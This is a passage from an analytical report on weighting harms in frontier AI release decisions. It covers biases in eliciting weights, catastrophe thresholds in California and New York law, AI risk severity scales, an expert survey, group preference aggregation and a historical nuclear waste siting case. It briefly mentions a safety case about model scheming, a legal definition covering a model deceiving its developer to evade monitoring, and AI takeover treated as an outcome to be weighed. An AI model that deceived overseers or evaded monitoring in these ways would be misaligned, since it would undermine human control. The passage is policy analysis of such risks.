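A likely cause is that people start by sharing the weight equally among the items and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* builds a correction on that idea. To see its effect, suppose the panel's real weights are the ones in the release decision, but its answers fall halfway between those and equal weights. With four rows, deaths, lasting control and benefits still have equal weights, so a death still counts as $10 million. Now the analyst splits deaths into three equal parts, one for each kind of misuse:

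| Outcome | Real weight | Equal share of six rows | Panel's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, three rows together | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Lasting control | 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| Unemployment | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.133 |
| Benefits forgone | 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.233 |

A death now counts as about $17 million, and lasting control, if it were certain, counts as about 580,000 deaths, down from one million. Splitting lasting control into takeover by AI systems and takeover by people would shift the weights in the opposite direction. Whoever drafts the list of outcomes can therefore influence the result without changing any forecasts.

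The effect may be less regular than this arithmetic suggests. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object that the early experiments averaged weights across large groups, and such averages tend towards even weights whatever individuals do. If Clara gives control 0.8 and deaths 0.2 while a colleague does the reverse, the average is 0.5 each, though neither thinks the two are equal. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports a later experiment in which splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its weight, so an analyst can't apply one standard correction to everybody.

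Keeping all deaths in one row, whatever their cause, avoids the problem for that outcome.

### Weights that are too even

People tend to weight attributes too equally even when no attribute has been split into parts. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, had 146 students weigh the features of public transport by five methods. Swing weighting was among the three that produced the most even weights. The two remaining methods, in which people compared attributes in pairs, showed less of this bias.

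The weights in the release decision (0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1) look suspicious in this light. Three equal numbers might reflect careful judgement, but a tired panel could easily produce them too. If the panel had given every row 0.25, a death would count as much as 200 person-years of unemployment instead of 600. Vetted access's lead over general release would grow from 0.02 to 0.10, mainly because unemployment would count for more.

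Rezaei and colleagues found less of this error with all five methods when students weighed broad groups first and then divided each group's weight among its members. But Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen note that earlier experiments suggested an attribute gets more weight when it appears higher in such a structure. A panel that groups its outcomes should therefore try a second grouping and see whether the weights change.

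### Whether there was a weight to find

All these errors could be noise around a real preference, but many psychologists, including Slovic, argue that people often have no exchange rate in mind until somebody asks, and then construct one from whatever the question makes easy to think about. On this view, Clara had no true answer that one method measured better than the other.

In an Internet experiment by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, participants used five methods to weight the attributes of a decision they had described themselves. The weights differed between methods, apparently because each method led people to choose from a limited set of round numbers. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) concludes that such numbers mostly reflect how people rank the attributes. They give little information about how much more one attribute matters than another, which an additive score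 needs.

Sceptics have a stronger case for doubting people's stated trade-offs about AI than about apartments, because renters have paid rent and commuted, while panel members have never permanently lost self-government. Some members will refuse to answer, and those who do answer may make up a number on the spot.

Yet if people construct their preferences while being questioned, the analyst can help them do it well, as Sun and colleagues argue in defence of structured methods. A person who has heard both sides of a trade-off, noticed a contradiction and resolved it has a better-founded view than someone who named the first number that came to mind, even if neither had a view beforehand.

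An analyst can find many contradictions by asking for a comparison that earlier answers already imply. If Clara says the swing in lasting control matters twice as much as the swing in deaths, and the swing in deaths matters three times as much as the swing in unemployment, then control must matter six times as much as unemployment. If she says ten when the analyst asks directly, at least one of her three answers has to change. An answer of six would not prove that her weights are reliable, because she could get it by multiplying two by three without thinking further about how bad a dictatorship would be.

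Pöyhönen recommends combining several methods and showing people the consequences of their weights while they can still revise them. In one experiment in the thesis, participants who knew more about the method made smaller errors. Most participants in this research were students with nothing at stake, so a real panel might take more care, but it would also face harder questions.

### Using a range of weights

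A panel that can't trust a single weight can use a range, as it could for losses that nobody can rank. Suppose its members can agree only that a death counts as $5 million to $20 million, and that certain lasting control counts as $5 trillion to $20 trillion. With the other exchange rates unchanged, the release decision comes out as follows:

| Value of a death | Control at $5 trillion | Control at $10 trillion | Control at $20 trillion |
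|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Vetted access, by $1.7 billion | General release, by $8.3 billion | General release, by $28.3 billion |
| $10 million | Vetted access, by $16.7 billion | Vetted access, by $6.7 billion | General release, by $13.3 billion |
| $20 million | Vetted access, by $46.7 billion | Vetted access, by $36.7 billion | Vetted access, by $16.7 billion |

The panel has no firm answer on whether general release or vetted access is better, and a score of 0.705 against 0.685 would have hidden that. It could use its remaining time to ask, in several ways, how much weight to give deaths relative to lasting control, since the choice depends on that.

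Internal use never comes first within these ranges. Even if the panel gave lasting control no weight, internal use would come first only if a death counted as more than about $76 million. The panel may have constructed the ends of these ranges too, and other questions might have produced wider ones. But while the errors in these experiments are large, few would turn $10 million into $76 million.

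## The trade-offs already written into laws and severity scales

A panel that can't trust its own trade-offs between harms could use ones that other people have already set. Legislators in California and New York have put deaths and dollar losses in the same legal definition. Risk analysts have put deaths, job losses and dictatorship on the same levels of a severity scale, a table that ranks different kinds of harm together. Few of them meant to set the value of a life or a democracy, but a developer that takes its definition of catastrophe from these documents will treat the harms grouped in them alike, whether or not anyone ever compared them.

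### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped at an expert level with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

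This line determines which risks a large developer must address in its published safety framework, and it helps determine which incidents the developer must report to the state. Crossing the line doesn't make a release illegal.

New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, originally covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists an amendment in March 2026. The text from the New York State Senate now uses California's thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

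The number of people in California's threshold had fallen in the same way. It was more than 100 in an earlier version of SB 53, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and 50 by the time of a later Assembly analysis. The final law kept the $1 billion threshold.

### A safety case with no definition of severe harm

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model wasn't able to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, but never defined severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found only a loose description in another of the company's papers. That description counted the permanent destruction of humanity as severe, but not a self-driving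 car crash, and left society to decide about everything in between.

The six reviewers couldn't assess the claim without a definition, so they wrote one: a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based it on the RAISE Act and on a British government scale whose "severe" level covers 101 to 1,000 deaths or billions of pounds of damage.

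Google DeepMind reasonably argues that a company shouldn't decide how much harm society will tolerate, but it could have published a provisional figure for others to criticise. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a model that might cause 500 deaths would contradict the company's claim.

Even the reviewers didn't consistently apply their definition of severe harm. To show that such harm doesn't require a cunning AI, they cite a faulty software change in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders, which is less than half of their $1 billion minimum.

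### Dollars per death

Developers have no standard severity scale to use. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that intolerable AI risk has no common definition or scale, and they chose not to recommend a standard severity scale.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) introduces a six-level severity scale for people who assess AI systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) adapts a five-level scale for a survey of 272 experts.

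Dividing the dollar figure in each definition or level by the number of deaths gives a rough price per death. The last column shows which option would score highest in the release decision at that price, with the dollar values of lasting control and unemployment unchanged.

| Source | Deaths | Damage | Dollars per death | Highest-scoring option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | 50 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $20 million | B: vetted users first |
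| RAISE Act before the amendment | 100 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $10 million | B: vetted users first |
| Barrett and colleagues | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | B: vetted users first |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 1 to 3.5 million | $10 million to $35 trillion | $10 million | B: vetted users first |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | A: general release |
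| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million | A: general release |
| Saeri and colleagues, level 3 | 1 (or an injury) | $1 million | $1 million | A: general release |
| Saeri and colleagues, level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $0.1 million | A: general release |

The highest price per death is 200 times the lowest. Robinson and colleagues gave an average of about $6.5 million for the value of a statistical life in 2010, which would be higher in today's dollars. California's ratio, about $20 million per death, is about three times that $6.5 million, and the ratio at the top of the survey's scale, about $100,000 per death, is about a sixty-fifth of it.

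### Why a legal trigger isn't a price

California's threshold, which either deaths or damage can meet, determines when a developer's duties begin. It doesn't imply that the state values a life at $20 million. Legislators could choose each number separately, one to cover weapons that kill people and the other to cover cyberattacks that only destroy property, without asking whether the two results are equally bad.

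Reading these thresholds as the price of a life leads to absurd results. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, so 51 people each losing a leg would be as bad as 51 deaths. Legislators probably lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 between two drafts of a bill to cover smaller attacks, not because they had decided that a life was worth twice as much.

The law also has no way to add different harms together. An incident that kills 40 people and does $900 million of damage falls below its thresholds, while one that seriously injures 51 people and damages nothing exceeds one of them. Yet if each death counts as $10 million and each serious injury as $1 million, the first incident does $1.3 billion of harm and the second $51 million.

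California set a much lower threshold for loss of control. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The term includes any loss of control over a frontier model that causes a death or bodily injury. It also includes some cases without injury, such as when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. One injury is not as bad as 51 deaths, but such incidents, like the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, matter mostly for what they reveal about future danger.

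SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes unemployment and the loss of self-government. Like most company frameworks, it also would not cover a bloodless takeover by executives using an obedient model. A developer that copied its list of outcomes from SB 53 would therefore leave out much of what the control row is meant to measure.

Fines don't reliably show how bad a harm is either. New York's amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The cut brought the penalty into line with California's maximum, though the harm itself hadn't changed.

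### A scale that is meant to equate harms

Wisakanto and colleagues intended the harms on each level to be equivalent. They set the death tolls first and then translated them into matching amounts of other harms, so we can fairly read their table as a set of exchange rates.

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | People out of work for a year or more, at least | People out of work per death |
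|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | 300 |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | 286 |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | 300 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn a living | |

The death tolls are based on the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Level 2 starts at 21, rounded to 20. Multiplying 21 by the next Fibonacci number, 34, gives 714 for level 3, and multiplying that by 55 gives 39,270 for level 4. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted the steps to grow faster and faster because harm from AI can spread from one part of society to others. The spacing is a convention, but it doesn't affect the exchange rates, which depend only on the other harms listed at the same level as each death toll.

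Two entries look like errors. At $10 million per death, damage at level 4 should start at $400 billion, so the table is probably missing a zero. The job figure at level 5 can't be right, since it is far below the figures for levels 3 and 4, and the pattern would put it at about one billion people. The low dollar figure at level 6 may be deliberate, because $10 million per death would imply $5,000 trillion of damage, which is probably more than everything in the world is worth.

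These slips could change an assessment. Assessors give each scenario a severity level and a likelihood level, and a grid converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Suppose there is a one-in-500 chance that a system puts 20,000 people out of work for a year. Those job losses should be rated severity level 2, which gives a risk level of 4. An assessor who took the level 5 entry literally would get 7. The tool reports the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so lower scores for other scenarios wouldn't offset the mistake.

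Most assessors would notice that 15,000 is too low, and the tool was still an early test version. The missing zero is harder to spot because it would move a scenario with $50 billion of damage from level 3 to level 4 without making the result look odd.

Where the table is consistent, it is a useful check on the weights in the release decision. It equates a death with about 300 people losing a year's work, compared with 600 under those weights. If the developer adopted the lower number and still valued a death at $10 million, a person-year of unemployment would count for about $33,000 instead of $16,700. Vetted access's lead over general release would then grow from less than $7 billion to about $23 billion.

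### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries and had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. The survey ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

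The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how severe they thought it would be by September 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

The scale had ten columns. Four of them are summarised here:

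| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained leak of basic data |
| 2 | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
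| 4 | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more people, up to mass surveillance |
| 5 | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or worldwide loss of privacy |

The other six covered infrastructure, property, the environment, harmful content, discrimination and human rights.

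Some rows put oddly matched harms at the same level. Election interference is level with a loss of $10,000, and an authoritarian takeover is level with both a loss of $100 million and anything from about a hundred deaths to a million. Saeri and colleagues themselves ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression, and they don't claim to know.

The financial column also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Six people tested the survey beforehand and objected that $10 billion was too low a minimum for a catastrophe, since some AI harms already cost more than that every year. Saeri and colleagues raised the minimum to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion.

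One expert's answer shows how a dollar estimate can determine a harm's severity level. The expert predicted that even with practical precautions, discrimination by AI would cause at least 100 deaths over five years, and that its financial cost would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. The deaths alone would barely put that harm at level 4. Five years at $20 billion comes to $100 billion, which puts it at level 5, the same level as a million deaths.

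### What the experts predicted

The five risks with the highest average severity were close together:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of level 5, no new precautions | Chance of level 5, practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
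| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | At least 5% |

Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching level 5. With precautions, none fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 24% chose power centralisation, the two most common choices. So people who study AI risk take concentrated power seriously alongside deaths from misuse. The experts also thought that AI users and the wider public were most exposed to harm, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments were most responsible for preventing it.

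The probabilities are less reliable than the ranking. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Nearly four-fifths of the experts were from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse event, which one tournament defined as about 800 million deaths.

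Average severity is a poor guide to priorities because it treats every step on the scale as equal. A risk certain to land at level 3 averages 3, and so does one with an even chance of level 1 or level 5. The first would kill at most 99 people, while the second could have a 50% chance of killing more than a million. The chance of level 5 is more informative, but that level covers different kinds of catastrophe. Multiplying power centralisation's 18% chance of level 5 by a million deaths would not give its expected toll, because an expert may have been thinking of $100 billion in losses and no deaths.

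For the same reason, a developer can't copy the 18% into its control row. The survey's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is very different from permanent rule. The figure also covers all AI over five years, while the control row covers the release of one model.

### How many deaths lasting control is worth

The survey's top severity level lists authoritarian lock-in alongside a million deaths, which happens to be the value given to lasting control in the release decision. The number matters a lot because general release becomes a better option than vetted access above about 1.33 million deaths, only a third higher.

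That break-even point comes from converting everything into deaths. Compared with general release, vetted access prevents 3,000 deaths. It also prevents a million person-years of unemployment, which count as 1,667 deaths, but it gives up $20 billion of benefits, which count as 2,000. Its net advantage before considering control is therefore 2,667 deaths. Against this, it raises the chance of lasting control by 0.2 percentage points. If *D* is the number of deaths that lasting control counts for, the two options are equal when:

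0.002 × *D* = 3,000 + 1,667 − 2,000 = 2,667

Dividing 2,667 by 0.002 gives the 1.33 million.

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues say lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues have no row for self-government, but they give examples of what an AI system with strong reasoning might cause at each level. They place unprecedented social control and oppression at level 5, and an AI system that takes power away from humanity at level 6.

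| Source of the comparison | Lasting control counts as | Higher-scoring option |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, minimum for level 5 | 1 million deaths | Vetted access, by about $7 billion |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, minimum for level 5 | 3.5 million deaths | General release, by about $43 billion |
| Saeri and colleagues, footnote | 100 million deaths | General release, by about $2 trillion |
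| Wisakanto and colleagues, minimum for level 6 | 500 million deaths | General release, by about $10 trillion |

Three of the four comparisons favour general release, but they are weak evidence for it. Wisakanto and colleagues wrote their examples to help assessors picture each level. Part of the harm from an AI takeover would also be deaths, which the developer already counts in the deaths row. Saeri and colleagues mention 100 million only to illustrate how far apart two harms on the same level might be.

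The survey's scale doesn't support vetted access either. Its top level starts at one million deaths and has no upper limit, so lock-in could count as one million deaths or 100 million and still belong in that level. A developer that knows only that lasting control is "catastrophic" on this scale doesn't yet know which option to choose.

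## Whose trade-offs should decide

The severity scales do not set a value for lasting control, so somebody still has to choose a number. The developer, a regulator, a panel of experts and the public all have some claim to choose it, and they would probably choose different numbers.

### Four candidates

The developer knows its model best, and any choice it makes already implies some trade-off. But it has a conflict of interest, because it earns the revenue from a release while most of the people who might die are outside the company. Its leaders have an even clearer conflict when the outcome at stake is lasting control, since they might be the ones who gain it by using the model internally.

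A regulator answers to elected politicians and can apply the same trade-offs to every company. If each company set its own, one developer might release a model that another would hold back, only because the first developer valued a life less. The main worry about regulators is that governments have interests of their own. A government that hopes to use a powerful model, or to get one before a foreign rival, may play down the danger of concentrated power. It may also ignore deaths abroad.

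Experts can foresee consequences that other people would miss. A virologist may know roughly how many people an engineered virus would kill, but that gives them no special authority on how much freedom or medicine people should give up to prevent those deaths. The choice of experts also matters and can be haphazard. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the experts who assessed terrorist threats for the department were largely those who happened to be available. It advised the department to record dissenting views and explain how they differed.

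The public has the strongest claim to decide trade-offs about lasting control, because it would lose its say. The main weakness of relying on the public is that few people have time to study the question, and people's answers can shift with the wording. Future generations and people in other countries would also have no vote.

Raman and colleagues recommend setting limits on AI risk through deliberation among many parties. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, with input from a range of trusted actors. Including many parties avoids having to pick just one to decide the trade-offs, but the participants still need a way to combine their views.

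### Adding up people's preferences

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under a few assumptions, a group can combine its members' preferences only by adding them up. Each person's choices must follow expected utility theory, and so must the group's. The group must also be indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Its utility then has the form:

*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

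Here *u*₁ is the first person's utility, and *a*₁ is the weight the group gives to it.

Harsanyi's result doesn't supply the weights. A utility scale, like a temperature scale, has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying all of one person's utility scores by ten doesn't change that person's choices, but it gives that person ten times as much influence on the total.

Suppose Maya thinks lasting control, if it were certain to happen, would be as bad as three million deaths, while Tom thinks it would be as bad as 100,000. They accept the same forecasts and agree on every other exchange rate in the release decision.

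| General release compared with vetted access | Maya | Tom | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage measured in deaths | +3,333 | −2,467 | +867 |
| Advantage on each person's own 0-to-1 scale | +0.063 | −0.101 | −0.039 |

If the analyst measures Maya's and Tom's preferences in deaths and adds them, general release wins. If the analyst first puts each person's preferences on a scale from 0 (every attribute at its worst) to 1 (every attribute at its best), vetted access wins. Measuring in deaths gives Maya more influence because she thinks more is at stake, and it would reward her for exaggerating. The 0-to-1 scales limit that influence, but they assume that the whole range of outcomes matters equally to both. Maya's and Tom's own choices don't show which assumption is right. Choosing between them requires a judgement that economists call an interpersonal comparison of utility, and somebody has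 to make it before the group can have a score.

Ralph Keeney and Craig Kirkwood extended the approach in 1975 to groups that care how good outcomes are distributed. They let the group's utility take the multiplicative form, with people in place of attributes. Suppose one coin toss makes Maya and Tom win or lose together, and another makes one of them win and the other lose. With equal weights, the additive formula scores both tosses at 0.5. A group that disliked unequal outcomes could give a single winner a score of 0.4 instead, and it would then prefer the first toss. But it would have to compare Maya's gains with Tom's to choose that 0.4.

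The analyst can also keep the parties' preferences separate. People usually weigh these preferences informally, but Keeney suggested stating each interested party's preferences in its own utility function. Maya and Tom would then see that they disagree about general release and vetted access but both rank internal use last.

### Disputes about facts and values

Maya and Tom accept the same forecasts, but people who disagree about policy often disagree about the facts too. *Differentiating Conflicts in Beliefs Versus Value Tradeoffs* (Dillon, Lester and colleagues, 2012) studied this with two groups of students and a group of police officers. Participants considered six options for gathering intelligence about threats from people inside the United States. They stated how they would trade off objectives such as privacy, civil liberty and security, and scored how well each option would meet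 each objective.

The groups gave the objectives different weights, but people who supported an option also scored it higher on every attribute than people who found it unacceptable. Dillon and colleagues call this a halo effect. Some people may support an option because they think it is better on every attribute. Still, more intrusive surveillance usually reduces privacy, so it is suspicious when supporters see an advantage on every attribute.

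A small halo effect could decide between general release and vetted access. If a supporter of general release lowers the estimates of deaths, lasting control and unemployment for that option by a tenth each, it improves by about $10.5 billion, which is more than vetted access's lead of less than $7 billion. The supporter could therefore get the answer they prefer while fully accepting the panel's weights.

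Averaging everyone's opinions doesn't fix this. Suppose one panel member cares only about deaths and another only about control. Each thinks vetted access would be one point better than general release on the outcome they care about and two points worse on the other, so both prefer it. If the analyst averages their forecasts, vetted access looks half a point worse on both outcomes. General release then wins under any weights, although neither member wants it.

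The panel should therefore try to settle the forecasts first, and the weights can come from different people than the forecasts do. *Multiattribute utility analysis as a framework for public participation* describes an exercise in which members of the public and other interested parties chose a site for a hazardous waste facility. The organisers credit its success to keeping technical judgements separate from value judgements.

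### Ranking risks in groups

Group discussion might help people form steadier views than they would give in a survey. H. Keith Florig and colleagues published a method for this in 2001. Participants read a standard summary of each hazard, covering expected deaths, illnesses and injuries, how well scientists understand it, and how much people can control their exposure. They rank the hazards alone and then in groups. They also weight these attributes, so the analyst can compare the ranking those weights imply with the ranking they gave directly.

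In a companion study, 218 risk managers used the method to rank the hazards facing pupils at a fictional middle school. The two kinds of ranking agreed reasonably well, and the managers were satisfied with how their groups reached decisions. Different people and groups also ranked the hazards similarly, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. A panel considering frontier AI decisions might likewise agree on an option without agreeing on weights.

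Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis later used the same method for homeland security, where the hazards included hurricanes, pandemic flu and terrorist attacks. Their study is closer to the AI case because participants had to compare familiar disasters with events that had rarely or never happened. But a group can rank pandemics above oil spills without deciding how much worse they are, so its ranking doesn't provide an exchange rate between the two harms.

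### What people want from AI regulation

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for workplaces, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

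People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. That gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to be statistically clear in China.

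Views on who should write the rules were less firm. Overall, people preferred governments to technology firms, but this preference was only about a quarter as large as their preference for safety. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Respondents with high incomes, good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Developers and AI experts mostly come from that group, so their trade-offs may not match the public's.

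We can't derive a weight from these answers because the proposals stated a purpose but gave no amounts. Respondents never had to say how much innovation they would give up for a given gain in safety. Someone who would delay $20 billion of benefits to save 3,000 lives and someone who would do so only to save 30,000 could both choose "safety" every time. "Safety" also covers several goals, since people might fear being killed, losing their jobs or living under constant surveillance.

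Researchers could add amounts to the proposals and work out exchange rates from people's choices. Those rates would then be subject to the errors people make with ranges and large numbers. For now, the survey is good evidence that most people disagree with a developer that puts speed first, but it can't show whether a death should count as $5 million or $20 million.

### Scoring five sites for nuclear waste

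The US government's search for a nuclear waste site included much of what a careful AI developer might try to do. A 1982 law required the energy secretary to nominate at least five possible sites for the country's first permanent repository for highly radioactive waste, then recommend three for detailed study. *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) put the cost of that study at up to $1 billion per site.

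The U.S. Department of Energy first compared the sites in December 1984, using three simple methods to combine their rankings. The National Research Council's board on radioactive waste called the comparison "unsatisfactory, inadequate, undocumented, and biased". The department replaced it with a full multi-attribute analysis (U.S. Department of Energy, 1986).

Analysts used 14 attributes for the consequences before workers sealed the store and two for those after. Of the 14, eight counted deaths, separating workers from the public, radiation from other causes, and the site from transport. Four were constructed scales for damage to scenery, historic places and wildlife, and for disruption to local communities. The other two were the costs of the store and of transport. The two attributes for the period after closure measured leaks of radioactive material, one over the first 10,000 years and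 the other from then until 100,000 years after closure.

Four senior managers at the department supplied the trade-offs for the period before closure. They counted a worker's death as $1 million and a death among the public as $4 million. They valued avoiding the worst level of community disruption at $500 million and avoiding the worst damage to scenery at $100 million. The analysts checked the independence conditions and used an additive model.

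The table shows the results before closure. All but the deaths column are in millions of dollars, and lower totals are better.

| Site | Expected deaths | Value of those deaths | Environment and communities | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 40 | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | 39 | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | 43 | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
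| Davis Canyon, Utah | 44 | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
| Hanford, Washington | 72 | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

Most of the expected deaths were from accidents at the site and on the roads and railways, and few were from radiation. Hanford had the most expected deaths because its store would need more labour to build and run.

Cost almost entirely determined the ranking. The cheapest and most expensive sites differed by $5.45 billion, while all other factors combined made a difference of at most $158 million. Multiplying the value assigned to each death by 25 did not change the ranking. The analysts explained that the department had already screened out sites likely to do badly on safety or the environment, but had not screened for cost.

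Long-term leaks hardly affected the ranking, because the analysts expected every site to perform extremely well after closure. The sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99 on a scale from 0 to 100. Hanford was again last, though its expected leaks in the first 10,000 years were 0.2% of the legal limit.

### Why the department chose Hanford

On May 28, 1986, Energy Secretary John Herrington announced that President Reagan had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford for study (The Radioactive Exchange, *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository*, 1986). His department had passed over the second-ranked site and chosen the one that ranked last.

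The U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gives the reasons for studying Hanford. The department's guidelines put cost among the least important considerations, and without cost Hanford ranked first for the period before closure. The cost estimates were also preliminary. Studying Hanford would cost about as much as studying the other sites, and the department could still reject it later if building there proved too expensive.

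The law also called for different kinds of rock where practicable. Yucca Mountain is volcanic tuff, Hanford is basalt, and the other three sites were salt. If salt turned out to have an unexpected flaw, three salt sites could fail together. Each site was scored separately, so the scores couldn't reflect the benefit of a varied set. This is the department's best argument, although the three top-scoring sites would already have included two kinds of rock.

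Its argument about cost is weaker. Without cost, Hanford beat Yucca Mountain by only $12 million, because building there would do little harm to scenery or local communities. It ranked last on deaths alone. The published figures also show how far the department had moved from its managers' trade-offs. Hanford would reach the top three on the score before closure only if a dollar of cost counted for less than about 1.4 cents. That is equivalent to valuing a death among the public at about $290 million instead of $4 million, and raising every other value except cost in proportion.

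The conflict existed from the start because the guidelines ranked considerations by importance without specifying how much of one to trade for another. Officials could agree that safety mattered more than cost, but they couldn't use that ranking to decide whether a difference of about 30 deaths between sites mattered more than a difference of more than $5 billion. In October 1985, the National Research Council's board had warned that turning such vague priorities into numbers might produce value judgements the department wasn't prepared to defend.

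Even with cost removed, the choice of the third site depended on how the department valued future lives. Hanford ranked in the top three if performance after closure had a weight below about 0.57, and Richton Dome took its place if the weight was higher. At the analysts' assumed rate of cancer deaths from leaks, a weight of 0.57 means accepting about five cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards. The department didn't announce a figure for this trade-off.

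### What the outside review covered

The board's final review, in April 1986, praised the method as "state of the art" and found no sign of bias in how the department had applied it. But the board didn't review the data or how officials had set the scores and trade-offs. It saw the pre-closure results for only one site, and it had asked not to see the rankings. One of the board's consultants, Detlof von Winterfeldt, later worked with Keeney on the homeland security value model.

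It also criticised the department for twice ignoring its advice to bring outside experts into the scoring. It suggested that officials might also have gained from seeking value judgements outside the department, and warned that relying on insiders could raise concerns about bias. It thought the method was mainly useful "to illuminate the factors involved in a decision", and that officials still had to make the decision themselves.

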